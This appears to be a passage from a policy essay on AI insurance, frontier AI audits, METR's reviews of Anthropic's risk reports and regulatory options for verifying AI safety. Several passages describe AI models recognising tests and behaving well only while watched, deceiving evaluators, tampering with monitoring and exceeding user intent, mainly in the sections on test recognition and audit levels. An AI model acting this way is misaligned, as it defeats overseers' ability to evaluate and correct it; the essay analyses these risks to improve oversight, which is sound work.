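Larkfield may not think it needs AI insurance, because it already has policies for professional mistakes and cyber attacks. Most older policies don't mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover a loss that AI helped to cause. As long as Larkfield believes it is covered, it has little reason to get certified in order to buy another policy.

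Insurers are now removing some of this ambiguity. The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can choose whether to use it. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion that affects cover for company directors and professional mistakes.

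Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 1,430 combinations, 461 had a visible public position. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these, excluded it in 91 and left the matter unclear in 127. AIUC claimed to cover 44 of the 55 threats, more than anyone else, while Munich Re's guarantee covered 12. But the researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it or used a broad enough phrase, so they treat their figures as an upper limit. Whether a policy pays would matter more to Larkfield than how many threats it claims to cover.

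Several companies sell AI cover, and some publish limits.

| Provider | Type of cover | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | Liability for AI failures | $25 million |
| Testudo | Liability from generative AI | $9.25 million per client |
| Munich Re | Guarantee of an AI model's performance | None listed |

The AIUC figure comes from Leung and colleagues, and the others come from Armilla AI and the insurer Atrium. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are all insurance agents that rely on other insurers' money. Fifty million dollars would be plenty for Larkfield, but according to Neely, AIUC's own pitch is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage.

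Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes how Armilla combines its cover with a policy from the insurer Chaucer, with rules agreed in advance for which one pays when a loss involves both a cyber incident and an AI failure. Clients then don't have to wait while two insurers argue. Armilla also includes an independent certification of the AI system with every policy. An insurer that does this creates demand for testing, but it needs only a report for its own use. The hospital might never see a trust mark, and a competing insurer might not accept the report.

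The hospital's own insurance could have a more direct effect on Larkfield. Employers buy cover against discrimination claims, and Leung and colleagues found that insurers in that market were asking for documented controls on bias. If the hospital's insurer asked how the hospital knows the ranking tool is fair, the purchasing manager would have good reason to ask Larkfield the same question. The hospital's decision would then also take into account some of the harm to rejected candidates, though again only the harm that leads to claims.

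In a survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO, 63% of executives wanted to buy AI insurance, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. This may overstate demand because, as with opinion polls about AI safety, people can easily say they want something before they know its price. Munich Re also sells AI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

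### When every client uses the same model

An insurer can use a certificate to assess Larkfield's own risk, but not the risk that many clients fail together. Suppose an insurer covers all 100 vendors in the example, collects $14 million a year and expects to pay $10 million. If claims are independent, it should have more than six in a year, or more than $30 million in losses, less than once in 200 years. Now suppose that every vendor builds on the same AI model, and once in 50 years that model fails in a way that leads to a claim against each of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the year the model fails costs $500 million, nearly 36 years of premiums.

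Leung and colleagues consider a single AI failure that affects many insurers' clients to be the one really new insurance problem that AI creates, and they found no public product that covers it. By contrast, they judged that false statements by AI met all six of their tests for an insurable risk, including independent losses and a limited maximum loss. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar concern from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers.

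Fire insurers had the same difficulty in crowded cities. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them, no matter how carefully they had chosen their clients. Insurers later used detailed street maps to avoid covering too many buildings in one district. An AI insurer could record which model each client depends on and limit its exposure to any one model. This would be harder than mapping buildings, because a few developers supply so much of the market and a vendor can change models overnight. The Washington think tank CSIS has proposed a government backstop for the largest correlated losses.

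Insurers also struggle to judge the models themselves. In June 2026 Gallagher Re said that developers' tests were not designed for underwriting and tend to measure performance instead of behaviour in real use (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). It was particularly worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners could use at the time. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) explains that insurers can't easily assess a model if independent testers have no access to it. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re said insurers might then charge everyone extra for the uncertainty.

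If half of Larkfield's expected claims came from failures of a shared model that its own auditors couldn't examine, its certificate would affect only the other half of the premium. The discount would fall from $52,000 to $26,000, and Larkfield would need 6.2% of its buyers to ask for the certificate, instead of 4.9%.

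## Safety certification for the most advanced AI

Larkfield's auditors can't examine the shared model behind its ranking tool, because the model belongs to another company. Only a handful of companies build models this advanced, and an audit of one of them could inform Larkfield, its insurer, the hospital and everyone else who relies on the same model. Specialists call these systems frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

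### A handful of developers and everyone else

A missing certification is easier to notice when there are only a few frontier developers. If five of six published an outside audit, journalists and governments would ask about the sixth, whereas nobody pays attention to one uncertified company among thousands of software vendors.

Auditors, however, would depend heavily on each client. Suppose six developers each spend $1 million a year on audits, and three audit firms have two of these clients each. A firm that lost one client would lose half its income, while the certifier with 50 clients in the earlier example would lose 2%. An assessor that takes no fees faces similar pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to examine the next model.

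Frontier AI often endangers people other than those who buy it. Larkfield's rejected candidates had at least applied to the hospital. But in Weil's example of a rogue model attacking an unrelated company, the victims might have no connection with anyone who could have asked for an audit.

Much of the evidence is also secret, sometimes for good reasons. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious people, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore have to trust whoever sees the evidence for them.

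An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and that some have switched to weaker versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. They want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The last difficulty, which hardly arises with ordinary products, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only until the tests ended. An AI model could develop similar behaviour without its developer intending it.

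Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal the tendency 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise the test. A model without the tendency always passes. If a dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model has the tendency from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises the test half the time and hides the tendency whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it always recognises the test and hides the tendency, the chance stays at 10% after a pass.

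Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evidence from ordinary use can help, since ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorts incidents by how deceptive an AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. But incidents can reveal only tendencies that have already caused trouble.

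### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and its work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of an outsider trying to check a developer's safety case. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

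Anthropic bases its argument in the misalignment section on eight claims. It considers its models unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and expects little harm from the faults it knows about. It thinks a severe unknown fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to keep faults that appear only in some situations from causing a catastrophe. An outside reviewer has to judge each claim and whether together they support the conclusion.

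Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

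This would be hard to turn into a certificate. A "low risk" seal would be consistent with METR's best guess, but many people would take it to mean that Anthropic's safeguards were good. The seal would also become less reliable as models improved, even if Anthropic's safety work got no worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

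Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators say that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose when these depended on the removed evidence. Better access therefore gave METR a firmer basis for its judgement but left readers less able to check it. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of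 the removed evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this opinion on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned, so a purchaser or regulator who wanted to act on the warning would have received it late.

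Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

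The objection about authority seems stronger than the suggestion that METR is too friendly. METR has published several findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline next time.

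### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. Their paper has more than 40 authors, including people from METR and AIUC and supporters of competing plans for regulation, though not every author endorses every claim. They propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

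An audit of one product can miss risks elsewhere in the company. Suppose auditors find that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but the developer's staff use a version of the same model without those safeguards. The finding would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from that company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They want audits to include the models used inside the company, the computers that run them, and how managers make safety decisions.

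Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
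| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training records; incident records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal safety messages; any decision they want to examine | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
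| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus physical inspections and checks on hardware by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that after three weeks they had found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Buyers could easily treat both reports as "a safety audit", so publishing the level should help them.

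Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already possible and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon.

By these definitions, METR's October review did not reach AAL-1, because the reviewers read a report and did not test the models. Its November work looks closer to AAL-2, though redactions in the published version make this hard for outsiders to judge.

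There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main specialist organisations had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50, while the UK government's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Private auditors couldn't provide the strictest audits if all the leading developers asked for them at once.

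### Who would pay

The fee is a much smaller obstacle for these companies than for Larkfield. A $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of a $10 billion fundraising round. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about leaks, delays and unwelcome findings.

Brundage and colleagues say that assessors today generally rely on a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. They discuss having insurers pay, regulators run a central fund, large business customers contribute, or an industry body collect a levy instead. For AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

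If six developers each paid a modest levy of $2 million a year, the fund would have $12 million, enough for a $1 million audit of each company and another $6 million for repeat checks. The fund's managers could also assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment method, because there is little evidence about which works best.

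### Waiting for somebody to ask

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to build a market based on these ideas. It is run by Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former senior policy researcher at OpenAI. AVERI develops standards and promotes audits, but does not plan to conduct audits itself.

When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that the organisation had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Its donors included AIUC and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI. Both stand to gain if more companies buy audits. AVERI had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but not from executives.

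Brundage expects insurers, investors and large customers to start asking for audits, even without a law. There is little public evidence that they have done so. Insurers have complained that they can't assess restricted models, but no insurer appears to have publicly made a frontier audit a condition of cover. Some purchasers are becoming interested in AIUC-1, but it certifies AI agents and doesn't examine everything a frontier developer does.

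Investors may soon have a stronger reason to ask for safety certification. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has filed the documents it needs to sell shares to the public. A serious accident could wipe out much of those shares' value, so a buyer might reasonably want an outside opinion on the risk. But an investor can own shares in several AI companies and accept that one may fail, while the public can't diversify away the risk of a catastrophe.

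Large customers have less power in this market than in the earlier examples. The hospital could reject one uncertified vendor and choose from nine others. A bank that needs the most capable model may have only two or three suppliers, and if none has a satisfactory audit, it will probably buy from one of them anyway.

Competing developers could become a more important source of demand. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators are the main way to verify a promise to slow AI development. A developer that slows down falls behind if its competitors secretly carry on, so it has good reason to want accurate audits of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually use AAL-4 audits to check compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

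### Promises with dates but no penalties

For now, politicians are asking for audits more visibly than customers are. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to use outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord contained four commitments without dates. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines.

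By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might check.

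These promises are voluntary. The White House has announced no penalty for breaking them and no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could fulfil its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit took two years or covered only one minor product.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess AI, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her examples are an assessor that helped design the controls it later examines and one that agrees to leave the most serious risks out of its report.

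Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance and audits companies for AIUC-1. She proposes remedies including minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would suit an established audit firm, but her commercial interest doesn't invalidate her criticism. She concedes that neither experience in auditing nor technical knowledge of AI qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. That seems right, since an accountant may miss that a model is hiding its abilities, and a machine-learning researcher may not know how to check whether managers follow their own rules.

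Europe's arrangement is somewhat firmer. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obtain independent evaluations, which can help them show that they comply with the AI Act. But the code excuses companies that can't find a qualified assessor, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a shortage of assessors could weaken the commitment. When they wrote, neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had signed the code.

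Illinois will go further under a law its governor signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law of its kind. Auditors can count on this demand more safely than on demand from a voluntary pledge, because the law requires the audits whether or not customers value them. Much will depend on which auditors qualify and how much developers can limit what those auditors see.

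Congress could still override the law before the first audit. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft of a federal AI bill by Anthropic that would have replaced so much state law that he doubted it was better than no bill. The draft may never become law, but it gives auditors a reason to hesitate before hiring staff for 2028.

### Licensing private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to say what AI developers must achieve and let private companies check whether developers have achieved it. The state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. Weil traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

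Supporters of private verification argue that legislators know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and that detailed laws quickly go out of date. Private verifiers can pay for rare skills and change their tests without waiting for a vote. Competition should also encourage them to find better methods.

| Measure | What it offers or requires | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
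| FRONTIER Act, US House | The largest developers must hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026; not known to have passed |
| SB 813, California | Certified developers get protection from some lawsuits | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut pilot | The state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates help developers in court | Became law in spring 2026 |
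| Virginia study | A state commission examines the IVO model | Ordered by July 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to buy verification, while Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies some legal protection but not full immunity. If courts give the certificate little weight, Connecticut could end up with five approved verifiers and hardly any clients.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs, which would face the same pressure to be lenient as credit rating agencies did. Legal protection would increase the damage, because it would give developers a reason to do only what the certificate requires.

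Supporters of IVOs reply that the licensing authority can withdraw the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil thinks this defeats the purpose. Overruling a verifier's technical judgement takes considerable expertise and independence, and a government that had both would have much less need for private verifiers.

This objection has merit but is probably too strong. The authority doesn't have to write every standard or examine every model. Each year it could repeat the audits of two out of six developers, chosen at random. This would take far fewer people than auditing all six, and no verifier could be sure of avoiding a check. The authority would still need technical staff with the same access as the private auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute is some evidence that a government can recruit such people, although the ability to test models is different from the power to penalise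 a verifier.

### Making an insurer responsible

Weil proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would act as the verifier or hire an outside assessor, and would pay if it underestimated the risk. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to decide whether each model was safe.

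Policies would normally last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's underlying files. The existing policy would cover small updates. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't see enough to judge the risk, so developers could lower their premiums by giving assessors better access.

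Weil argues that insurers don't need a long claims history to price coverage for frontier AI. Insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a record of losses, and American nuclear insurers covered reactors that had never melted down. For frontier AI, they could start with evaluations, the computing power used in training, and how the developer releases its models. Early prices might be inaccurate, but an insurer that kept charging too little would lose money.

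Insurance-backed certification is weakest for extreme catastrophes, because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer's policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million. If the insurer's assessor misses a fault that doubles the risk, the expected harm to the public rises by $1 billion a year, while the insurer's expected payment rises by only $5 million.

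Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect such risks, and that an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor does. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have public officials supervise the risks that premiums don't cover. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

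Weil also answers that precautions against smaller losses reduce the risk of larger ones. He points to a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed. An insurer that demanded better containment to prevent ordinary claims would also make some catastrophes less likely. This argument is persuasive for security failures, but less so for a model that recognises tests and behaves well until it can do serious harm, because that model might cause few small claims and so give the insurer little warning.

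### Sending in public inspectors

Governments could also inspect developers directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme run by the US Department of Energy and bar those that refused from deploying their systems. Fines would start at $1 million a day.

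The argument for public inspectors is that they don't need to win clients. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and a plant's owner can't replace them with more lenient ones. Public inspectors can also act on behalf of people who buy no AI and have no contract with a developer.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. An embedded evaluator such as METR has no comparable power.

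Public inspectors have weaknesses too. AI companies can pay technical specialists much more than most governments can, and a new administration may cut an agency's budget or tell it to be lenient. Inspectors also lose little money if they are wrong. Supporters of IVOs are right that an agency may struggle to keep up with the technology, but an agency that tried to supervise IVOs closely would have the same problem.

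### The same questions for each plan

| | Licensed IVOs | Compulsory insurance | Public inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged to ask? | The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act; nobody under Connecticut's pilot | All developers covered by the law | The public agency |
| Who chooses and pays? | Usually the developer | The developer chooses and pays the insurer, which chooses the assessor | The government chooses; taxpayers or an industry levy pay |
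| What does the assessor see? | What the licence rules and contract guarantee | What the insurer demands before offering cover | What the law lets inspectors demand |
| Who loses if the assessor is wrong? | Victims; the IVO may lose clients or its licence | The insurer up to the policy limit; victims beyond it | Victims; officials may face political blame |
| What does a failed audit trigger? | A report to regulators or the loss of a legal benefit | A higher premium or refusal of cover | An order, a fine or a ban on the product |

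Compulsory insurance gives insurers, who employ the assessors, the strongest financial reason to estimate ordinary losses accurately. Public inspection does the most to stop developers from choosing friendly assessors. Licensed independent verification organizations may adapt the fastest, but the bills so far leave them the most dependent on the companies they examine.

None of these plans guarantees that assessors see enough. A developer could offer an insurer carefully selected test results, and the insurer might accept them to win a large client. Inspectors with a legal right to enter a building could still miss a secret training run on rented computers elsewhere. A licence, an insurance policy or a law could require the access listed in the AAL table, so that access doesn't depend on which plan is chosen.

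The consequences of failing a review also matter. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR could publish that criticism but had no power to make Anthropic withdraw a model or delay the next one.

Legal powers help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had found many of the problems and had the authority to demand changes, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time.
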